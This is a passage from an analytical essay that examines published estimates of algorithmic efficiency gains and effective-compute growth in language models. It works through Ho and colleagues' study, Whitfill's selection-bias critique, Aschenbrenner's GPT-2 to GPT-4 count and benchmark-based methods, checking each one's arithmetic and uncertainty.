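A difference of less than a month in the doubling time changes the total by a factor of three, and the totals at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of almost 90,000. The figure of 22,000 is therefore rough. If the central estimate is right, the total is somewhere in the thousands or tens of thousands.

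For physical compute, Ho and colleagues relied on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. Ho and colleagues took this to mean about a million-fold growth over the same nine years. But doubling every six months gives 18 doublings in nine years, or about 262,000-fold growth, and million-fold growth would take ten years.

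Rounding to six months explains part of the gap. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months (range 5.0 to 6.2) for all 98 models since 2010, which implies growth of 640,000× over nine years (range 175,000× to 3.2 million×). A million is above the central estimate but within the range. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute started about a hundred times or more above the trend and then doubled only every ten months. They were not confident that this group was distinct.

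Ho and colleagues multiplied their two figures to get a 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute, and attributed slightly under two thirds of it to physical compute. Physical compute contributed 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%. If physical compute doubled exactly every six months and algorithmic efficiency exactly every 8.4 months, the total would be only about 2 billion-fold, but physical compute's share would still be 58%. Rounding therefore affects the total much more than the split between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

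### Compute's share, and the transformer's

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how much of the fall in perplexity between pairs of models came from larger models and datasets, and how much from using them more efficiently. They attributed more of the fall to scale.

| From | To | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
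| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Across all the pairs tried, scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and better methods for 5 to 40%. These percentages are shares of the fall in perplexity, while the 58% is a share of orders of magnitude, so the two need not agree. The percentages also depend heavily on the pair. GPT-2, for example, was much larger than the transformer in the table but appeared only a year later, so methods had little time to improve.

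Better methods accounted for a smaller share of the performance gains in more recent models. Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress itself, so they think the most likely reason is that developers began increasing compute faster.

They also estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term to the formula that lowers the loss of every model with that design. The transformer reduced loss by only 4.6%, but because loss falls so slowly with compute, this corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) at a training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about two years of progress at one doubling every 8.4 months. The real contribution may be larger, since the transformer may also have made it practical to train on much more compute, which the formula would count as scaling.

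### What the published models can't show

Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. To observe one, they would need an old model trained with an enormous amount of compute and a recent model that matched it with very little. Probably nobody in 2014 trained a model with that much compute. They also warn that their results are not compelling evidence that an extremely small new model could match a very large older one, because some recent methods may give little or no benefit at small scale.

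Direct comparisons are possible only over shorter periods. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the losses of three well-known ones, and measured how fast the compute needed to reach each loss fell. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's loss, every 6.9 months for Gopher's, and every 14.9 months for that of the 2019 model Megatron-LM. These halving times are consistent with the main estimate, but each comes from a few models.

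Newer models tend to be trained with more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of new methods. If every developer had used exactly four times as much compute each year, no statistical method could separate the two. The fit can do so only because some models depart from the trend, such as small models published late. The estimate is less reliable when these models are few or unusual in other ways.

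Researchers also changed how they measured loss over the period. Changes in how they prepare the test text can affect perplexity by about 10%, as much as a year of algorithmic progress by the main estimate. The choice of training text can have a larger effect. In one reimplementation of a small GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text while keeping the total amount of training data fixed lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that would count as nearly four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect such cases to affect only a few of their models, and they doubt that average testing practice shifted enough each year to explain the trend. But their method can't distinguish better algorithms from better data.

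### Revised figures and a wider interval

The results changed in the version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. The preferred formula gave a doubling time of 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), equivalent to 3.9× a year. Pooling the different formulas gave 7.5 months, or 3.0× a year, which is the doubling time that produces 22,000× in nine years. The estimated gain from the transformer rose from 7.2× to 9.6×.

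The estimated compute savings from balancing parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended fell between the preprint and the conference version. They went from a factor of 1.75 to 1.25 at GPT-2's scale, and from 4 to 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary written for the original release, equates the savings with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. With the revised savings and a doubling time of 7.5 months, the figure would be about two to five months.

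The rate now often quoted from the study is 3× a year. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, which he says is wider than the original paper's because it uses updated data. The abstract of the conference version gives the same range as a 90% interval, expressed as a doubling time of 2 to 22 months.

The upper end is not credible as a long-run rate. Growth of 64× a year for nine years would multiply efficiency by 18 quadrillion, while growth at the lower end would multiply it by about 30. Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about the fastest values but include them for transparency. The range extends this far because the data constrain the growth rate only weakly.

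Parker Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, though Ho says that correcting it made little difference to the numbers. Whitfill's other objection is more serious because it concerns the method.

### Do laboratories with better methods train larger models?

The augmented scaling law assumes that all models published on the same date use equally good methods, but some laboratories have better methods than others. If these differences were unrelated to the size of the training run, they would only add noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they probably are related, because a laboratory can learn from small experiments how good its method is before deciding how much compute to use.

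Suppose a tenfold increase in effective data lowers the loss by 0.10, and better methods multiply effective data by 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. Two laboratories each increase their training data tenfold every year, and one always uses ten times as much as the other. Each laboratory's loss then falls by 0.15 a year, with 0.10 due to extra data and 0.05 due to better methods.

An analyst who knows only the losses, dates and amounts of data has to estimate the effect of data by comparing the two laboratories in the same year. If their methods are equally good, the analyst finds the correct value of 0.10. If the laboratory with more data also has a method twice as good, the difference in loss is 0.13. The analyst credits all of it to data, and so attributes only 0.02 of the yearly improvement to better methods.

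| Method of the laboratory with more data | Estimated effect of ten times the data | Yearly fall left for better methods | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.2× (correct) |
| Twice as good | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.4× |
| Half as good | 0.07 | 0.08 | 14× |

The error also appears when we compare two models trained on the same amount of data, which in the example are the larger laboratory's model from one year and the smaller laboratory's model from the next. If the larger laboratory has the better method, we are comparing the better method from the first year with the worse method from the second, so progress looks slower than it is, and if the larger laboratory has the worse method, progress looks faster than it is.

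Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the estimated rate of progress is too low when better methods tend to be used in the larger training runs of the same year, and too high when they tend to be used in the smaller ones.

The companies with the most data may also have the most skilled engineers. But a company with a better method may be able to release the leading model without a very large training run, and so have no reason to pay for one. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

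To find out how large the error could be, he ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection, but with invented losses that assumed a true rate of progress in the use of data of 45% a year. The standard analysis gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of the method and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed methods differ between laboratories, and he cautions against taking them too seriously. But 93% is close to the rate of about 90% a year implied by the preprint's own coefficients for data, so a true rate half as high, combined with a moderate negative correlation, could have produced what Ho and colleagues found.

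Whitfill also roughly estimates the real error. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed and selection can't occur, the exponent β for data is about 0.37, compared with the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues got. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so if the experimental value is right, their estimate is about nine times too high. The doubling time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

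This is weaker evidence than the simulation. The value 0.37 comes from a formula with a large unavoidable loss, and describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. The value 0.04 comes from a formula without an unavoidable loss, so it describes the whole loss, which would fall more slowly in percentage terms even without selection. Ho and colleagues tried adding an unavoidable loss, but the fitted value was about zero and the exponent didn't change, which suggests that their data can't separate the unavoidable loss from the rest. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass argument, and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons.

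In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepts Whitfill's main point. He writes that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is clearly false, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks algorithmic efficiency probably improves several-fold each year, partly because other methods also give fast rates. Newer models suggest even faster progress. For example, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a median of 16× a year.

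That agreement provides only partial support, because most of the other estimates also come from published models whose developers chose how much compute to use. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their methods. An unexpected chip shortage might be one. Researchers can instead run experiments in which they set the compute themselves, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain.

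## Counting the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known public estimate of the growth in effective compute from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). It appeared in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024), the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000-fold to a million-fold, and used this estimate to argue that a second jump of similar size would follow by the end of 2027.

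Aschenbrenner attributes 3.5 to 4 of those orders of magnitude to physical compute and 1 to 2 to algorithmic efficiency. He counts only gains in base models, meaning models straight out of pre-training. Gains from chatbot training, tools and similar additions, which he calls "unhobbling", are additional.

### Physical compute

Aschenbrenner took his compute figures from Epoch AI, whose current estimates differ mainly for GPT-2.

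| Model | Published | Figure in the 2024 count (FLOP) | Epoch AI's current figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

He writes that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times GPT-2's compute, but his own figures give 2,000 to 10,000 times. The difference probably comes from rounding. GPT-3 used 75 times GPT-2's compute, or 1.9 orders of magnitude, which he rounds to 2. GPT-4 used 27 to 133 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.4 to 2.1 orders of magnitude, which he rounds to 1.5 to 2. The rounded values add up to 3.5 to 4, and 3.5 orders of magnitude is about 3,000 times.

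With Epoch AI's current figures, the growth is about 11,000×, or 4.0 orders of magnitude, slightly above the top of his range. The change comes almost entirely from halving the estimate of GPT-2's training compute, and the lower estimate looks more plausible. By the formula 6ND, the old estimate of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would mean that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, processed about 440 billion tokens in training, more than GPT-3's 300 billion. The lower estimate implies about 210 billion.

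The GPT-4 figure is the shakiest of the three, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training data. Epoch AI calculates it from the hardware and the training time. Readers can repeat the calculation with numbers from *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post from around the end of 2023. The post quotes SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry publication, for about 25,000 A100 chips running for roughly 95 days, and gives a reported utilisation of about 34%. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, so

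25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate, but it is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI also relies on secondhand reports, quite possibly the same ones.

A range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute is reasonable if the reported chips and training time are roughly right. With those figures, perfect utilisation would give 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 15% utilisation would give about 10²⁵. Epoch AI's "speculative" grade allows for an error of a factor of 31 either way, which seems too pessimistic here. At the low end of that wider range, GPT-4 would have used only about twice GPT-3's compute.

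GPT-2 is also an unusual starting point. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute grew 163-fold in 15 months, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it grew 68-fold in almost three years, or 0.66 orders of magnitude a year, close to the frontier trend of 0.7. Aschenbrenner attributes the first jump to an "overhang", as OpenAI went from a smaller experiment to using a whole data centre. Other entries in Epoch AI's data support this explanation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee used as much training compute as GPT-2 three years before it, and Google's T5-11B used 17 times as much eight months after it. Part of the 11,000× growth therefore came from OpenAI catching up with the amount of compute other developers were already using, which could happen only once.

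### Where the 1 to 2 orders of magnitude come from

The estimate of growth in training compute is fairly reliable. The estimate of algorithmic gains is much less reliable, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-4 was made, so Aschenbrenner has to infer the gains from several kinds of indirect evidence.

He relies most on a trend of half an order of magnitude a year in algorithmic efficiency, which he takes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers and Ho and colleagues' study of language models. Over the four years between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4, that gives 2 orders of magnitude. In a footnote, he gives what he calls a conservative lower bound of 1 order of magnitude. He reasons that perhaps only about two years of progress should count, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI said that GPT-4 had finished pre-training in 2022.

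So the range of 1 to 2 reflects uncertainty about the number of years but not about the rate. The rate is also rounded up a little. A halving time of nine months, the main image result, is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, and the preprint's 8.4 months for language models is 0.43. Neither study gives a rate for OpenAI in particular. A field-wide average could easily be wrong for one laboratory over a short period, and the assumption that GPT-3 added nothing implies that progress can stall for over a year within a single series.

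#### API prices

Aschenbrenner also looks at what OpenAI charged developers to use its models. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens when it came out. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, although it was far more capable.

He makes a rough calculation from this. In compute-optimal training, the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters. The running cost should therefore have grown by half as many orders of magnitude as effective compute. It apparently didn't grow at all, so he suggests that better methods supplied about half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Physical compute grew by 1.8 orders of magnitude between the two models, so the algorithmic gain would be another 1.8, or roughly 68×.

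That is somewhat more than the 1.4 that his own trend gives for the same 2.8 years. He calls the calculation naive and wrong in various ways. One basic problem is that a method that gets more from each FLOP doesn't by itself make the next model smaller. If OpenAI used 68 times as much physical compute in the compute-optimal way, it would still train a model about eight times as large, however efficient the method. The steady price must have another cause, such as faster chips, better software for running models, a mixture-of-experts design with fewer active parameters, or a smaller profit margin.

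GPT-3 was also too large for its training compute, with 175 billion parameters when about 51 billion would have been best. Under the corrected scaling law, a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's compute would have a little over 400 billion parameters, only about 2.4 times as many as GPT-3. So most of the apparent saving may come from OpenAI fixing the balance between parameters and data, a gain that Aschenbrenner counts separately.

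A model's price may not reflect what it costs to run. A company can sell at a loss to win customers or charge extra while it has no rivals, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing. Training and running costs can also move in opposite directions, because training a small model far past the compute-optimal point raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of running the model.

His most striking prices are from after GPT-4 came out. GPT-4o cost six times less than GPT-4 for input and four times less for output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed nearly as well as GPT-4, cost 85 times less for input and 57 times less for output. He also estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. That estimate starts with Google's Minerva, which had to attempt each problem 64 times and take a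 majority vote. He assumes a 20-fold fall from Minerva to GPT-4 and a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, or 600-fold in total. Both factors are deliberately cautious, but they describe the cost of getting answers, and the larger one covers the period after GPT-4. They make fast progress in methods more believable, but they don't measure how much less compute GPT-4's training needed.

#### Compute-optimal training

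According to Aschenbrenner, balancing parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gives a gain of 3× or more, and the gain grows with scale. This gain is the easiest to check, because the scaling law predicts the loss of any combination of parameters and data. We can use it to calculate how little compute a well-balanced model would need to match GPT-3's predicted loss.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, a well-balanced model needs about a third of GPT-3's compute, so the gain is 3.0×. Besiroglu and colleagues found those constants to be wrong. With the corrected ones, the model needs about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, or 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the gain is only about 1.65×, or 0.2 orders of magnitude instead of 0.5.

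Aschenbrenner is right that the gain grows with scale. If OpenAI had kept following the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues from GPT-3 up to GPT-4's compute, it would have trained a model of almost 4 trillion parameters on less than a trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, a balanced model could match its performance with about 4.4 times less compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, and the conference version of the study by Ho and colleagues found only a 1.6-fold saving at the scale of PaLM, which used about an eighth of GPT-4's compute. Any gain from 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude is defensible, provided that GPT-4's training was close to balanced.

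#### A better transformer recipe

The last piece is a 6× gain from small changes to the transformer, including a different way of encoding word positions and a different optimizer. The figure comes from a graph in Albert Gu and Tri Dao's paper introducing Mamba, a rival to the transformer. Gu and Dao trained models in the style of GPT-3 alongside models with the newer recipe, and the newer ones needed about a sixth as much compute to reach the same loss.

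This compares actual training runs on the same text, so it is better evidence than prices. But *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* notes that the largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 100,000 times more. The post adds that gains of this size often shrink in larger models. As partial evidence, it cites Llama-65B and Chinchilla, which performed about equally well with nearly the same compute budget, even though only Llama used the newer way of encoding positions.

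Small-scale results don't agree with one another either. Gundlach and colleagues got a combined gain of 1.33× for four changes to the transformer since 2017, or 2.7× when they read it from individual runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same research group, puts the combined gain from most of the innovations the group tested at under 10×. OpenAI hasn't said which of the changes GPT-4 includes.

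Multiplying the two measured pieces gives a rough test. Aschenbrenner's values give 3 × 6 = 18×, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, which is well within his range. The lower values give 1.65 × 1.33 ≈ 2.2×, or about a third of an order of magnitude. Neither product includes mixture-of-experts designs, better data or anything OpenAI kept secret, so the lower one is probably too low. Aschenbrenner does mention mixture-of-experts, but his example is Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model released after GPT-4. Google said it beat the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra with significantly less compute.

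### The same count with the interval left in

Aschenbrenner says the estimate for language models has wider error bars than the one for images, but his total omits them. The table adds them by applying the doubling times from Ho and colleagues to three periods: the two years he uses for his lower bound, the 3.5 years from GPT-2's release to the late summer of 2022, and the 4.1 years between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4.

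| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Gain over 2 years (OOMs) | Over 3.5 years (OOMs) | Over 4.1 years (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (fast end of the preprint's interval) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 7.5 months (conference version, formulas pooled) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 8.4 months (preprint's central estimate) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 14.3 months (slow end of the preprint's interval) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

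Over the longer periods, the central estimate gives 1.5 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, in the upper half of his range of 1 to 2. The interval runs from 0.9 to 3.3, more than twice as wide as his. If only two years should count, the slow end of the interval gives half an order of magnitude, so 1 isn't a very conservative lower bound. The conference version's widest interval, doubling times of 2 to 22 months, would give between 0.6 and more than 7 orders of magnitude over 3.5 to 4.1 years, which is too wide to constrain the estimate much.

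This check shares a source with the original count, so it isn't surprising that their central estimates agree. It is also open to Whitfill's objection that the underlying rate may be badly biased in either direction.

Adding the physical compute back gives a total of 5.5 to 5.8 orders of magnitude when central values are used for every input. If GPT-2 used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-4 used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, and algorithmic gains were 0.9 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, the total runs from 4.5 to 7.6. The extremes are unlikely to occur together, so 7.6 is higher than a reasonable upper end. Even so, 4.5 to 6 is best read as a range of plausible central guesses. Physical compute is the most certain part of the total and supplies about 70% of the orders of magnitude in the central case.

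### What a GPT-3-level model would need four years later

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* considers what OpenAI would need, about four years after the original GPT-3 run, to pre-train an equally capable model. The median estimate is 170 times less compute and 414 times less hardware.

Nobody trained such a model. The author listed six kinds of improvement and gave each a probability distribution based on published results and personal judgement, then repeatedly drew one value from each distribution and multiplied the six values together.

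| Improvement | Assumed gain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better transformer recipe | 1.25 to 6× | 80% |
| Mixture-of-experts design | 1.25 to 5× | 90% |
| Unpublished innovations | 1.5 to 13× | 80% |
| Balance of parameters and data | 1.5 to 4.5× | 80% |
| Better data | 1 to 6× | 80% |
| Better use of the hardware | 1.7 to 3.3× | 80% |

The last row explains why the two answers differ. Compute is the number of operations, so it doesn't matter how much of the time the chips sit idle. Hardware here means chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's peak speed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days and reached only 19.6% of their peak speed. Two years later Google reached 46.2% with PaLM. A developer who goes from 20% to about 50% needs 2.5 times fewer chip-hours for the same operations, and 170 × 2.5 is close to 414. (The author counts lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip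 do more operations a second, in the same row.)

The 414× is adjusted for peak speed, so it doesn't include the benefit of newer chips. An H100 is 7.9 times as fast as a V100, so 1,264 H100s have the same peak speed as OpenAI's original cluster. On the post's median estimate, those H100s could train a GPT-3-level model in about 50 minutes. The relevant number for effective compute is 170×.

A 170× fall over four years is 3.6× a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, slightly above the rate in Aschenbrenner's count. But the two estimates share evidence. The post takes the top of its range for the transformer recipe from the same 6× comparison, and its central estimate of the gain from balancing parameters and data is the same 3×. Replacing that 3× with 1.65× would lower the 170× to about 90×.

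The range for unpublished innovations is close to a guess. One argument for it was that Gemini Ultra seemed to have used four to five times as much compute as GPT-4 without doing much better on language tasks, which suggested that OpenAI had better methods. Epoch AI now estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, which weakens the argument. Without the row for unpublished innovations, the median would fall to roughly 40 or 50×. The author admits to not being a machine-learning practitioner and finds it suspicious that all six gains are similar in size.

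For comparison, the post calculates that Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model at the time implied 28 times less compute and 93 times less hardware over the same four years. Two reasonable estimates of the same quantity therefore differ by a factor of six in compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another forum post, gives a more recent comparison, in which the open-source project nanochat matches GPT-2's performance at 1/600 of the training cost. This figure comes from an actual training run, which is a clear advantage over a simulation. But cheaper and faster computing explains part of the saving, and the author still doubts that training efficiency has improved exponentially.

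### From preschooler to high-schooler

Aschenbrenner compares the models to students of different ages. GPT-2 was like a preschooler, because it could put together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3 was like an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student who does well in exams. He reasons that if 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute took OpenAI's models from preschool to high school, a similar increase might take models from high school to the level of experts.

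He acknowledges that the comparison is highly imperfect. It does convey how large the change was, and few people who used all three models would dispute their order. It is much harder to justify as a scale, because which human a model resembles depends on the test. On MATH, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and GPT-4 scored 42.5% before its release, so by that test it already resembled a graduate student. GPT-2 could write a grammatical paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can do, but it failed at things that most preschoolers manage.

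The steps don't match the orders of magnitude very well either. Going from preschool to elementary school took 2.2 orders of magnitude, if GPT-3 was just a larger GPT-2. Going from there to the end of high school, which covers about twice as many years, took 1.8 orders of magnitude of physical compute and perhaps 1 to 2 more from better methods. We can't work out from two steps with loosely chosen labels how many school years an order of magnitude is worth, or whether the next one is worth as much as the last.

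Counting orders of magnitude between base models also leaves out the part of the change that came from post-training. GPT-2 was a base model, while people who were impressed by GPT-4 were mostly using a version trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Aschenbrenner reports that later versions of GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, credited post-training for the improvement.

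There is better evidence that more compute reliably improves performance, at least for one kind of task and one family of methods. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's finding that performance on a set of coding problems improved along a consistent curve over a million-fold range of training compute, ending with GPT-4. OpenAI measured performance by averaging the logarithm of the rate at which models solved each problem.

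Loss also follows compute smoothly, but its values don't resemble school grades. The corrected scaling law predicts a loss of about 2.28 for a model with GPT-2's size and compute, and about 1.90 for a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's compute. These aren't the models' actual losses. Four orders of magnitude more physical compute lower the predicted loss by about 17%, but the formula doesn't predict which skills the models will gain. To find out, researchers have to test the models on tasks and relate the scores to compute.

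## Estimates based on benchmark scores

Loss became a less useful measure of progress as developers put more work into the later stages of training. The main loss-based estimate, about 3× a year, covers only the pre-training of models up to 2023, so it excludes gains from training models to follow instructions or reason at length. More recent studies therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models and usually score from 0 to 100%.

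A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 was far more capable than its predecessor GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 models would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Leading models tend to approach the top score on a new benchmark within a year or two, which is too short a period to measure a trend in algorithmic efficiency.

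### Putting many tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

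The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. Some models have scores on both an easy benchmark and a harder one, which lets the team place the two on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 4, it would predict 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5.

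The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula does not include dates or training compute, so it does not require the trend to be steady.

A single number can't describe a model completely. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers may also tune their models to the tests they advertise. To check for this, the team made two estimates of capability, one from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and one from benchmarks they hadn't. The estimate from reported benchmarks was 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A constant advantage would not change the estimated rate of progress, but one that grew over time would inflate it.

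### Separating compute from methods

To get from capability to algorithmic efficiency, the team used a second formula:

C = k × log F + b

F is training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The number k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

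Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. The team had enough results for three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. On average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. The team then calculated b for all the models with compute estimates, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier of capability:

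e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate is therefore 6× a year. Because k comes from models with the same recipe, Whitfill's objection to measuring the effect of compute by comparing rival laboratories does not apply. But k is based on twelve models from one company, and the three families give different values for it.

| Family | k | Rise in b per year | Fall in required compute per year | 95% interval |
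|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2 to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1 to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7 to 50× |

A small error in k has a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. If k is lower, growing compute explains less of the improvement, so better methods must explain more of it, and each unit of capability also corresponds to more compute. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

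The main analysis leaves out distilled models. Including them gives an estimate of about 5× a year. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9× a year, with estimates ranging from 3× to 40×.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst divides credit between compute and methods, as two more versions of the estimate show. When the team estimated k from all models at once, they got 0.22, and progress of only 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5×). That k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this version credits compute with some of the gains from better methods. When they instead put release date into the same regression as compute, they got 20× a year (95% interval 7 to 40×), which implies a k of about 0.12. The data give little indication of which estimate is closer to the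 truth.

All the versions assume that better methods raise b and don't change k. If newer methods also benefit more from extra compute, the rate depends on the scale of training. The team didn't have enough data to test for this.

### Following the cheapest model

A more direct approach, which doesn't need k, is to pick a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and then note each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute is falling. Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in Epoch AI's newsletter.

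Aaron Scher used this method in his December 2025 study for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For models from 2023 to 2025, he took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. He drew a separate line for every five points on the index, then averaged the slopes, weighting each by how reliable he judged the line to be. The weighted average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The median slope was 16×. Taking other evidence into account, he expected 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

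The difference between Scher's weighted average of 60× and the median of 16× comes almost entirely from two of the lines. Required compute fell about 30,000× a year at 45 points on the index and 210× a year at 25 points. Dropping the 45-point line lowers the weighted average to 25×, and dropping both lowers it to 17×. The median is the safer summary, but no line passes through more than eight models, and some pass through only two.

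As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year. But it also wrote about seven times as much text while answering the index's questions, which offset some of the savings in training by adding to the compute needed to run the model.

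The Rosetta Stone paper also uses this approach, with capability bands 0.3 units wide. Its median estimate is about 10× a year, but estimates for individual bands range from 2× to 400×. The estimated fall is 300× a year for models between 1.3 and 1.6, but 10× for models between 1.4 and 1.7, so moving the band by 0.1 units, or about two months of progress at the frontier, changes the result thirtyfold. The paper gives these estimates in an appendix and describes them as less reliable than its main one.

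#### GPT-5 and Grok 4

One pair of models shows how such extreme slopes arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about five times less training compute. If we treat this as a month of algorithmic progress and extend it over a year, we get

5¹² ≈ 244 million× a year

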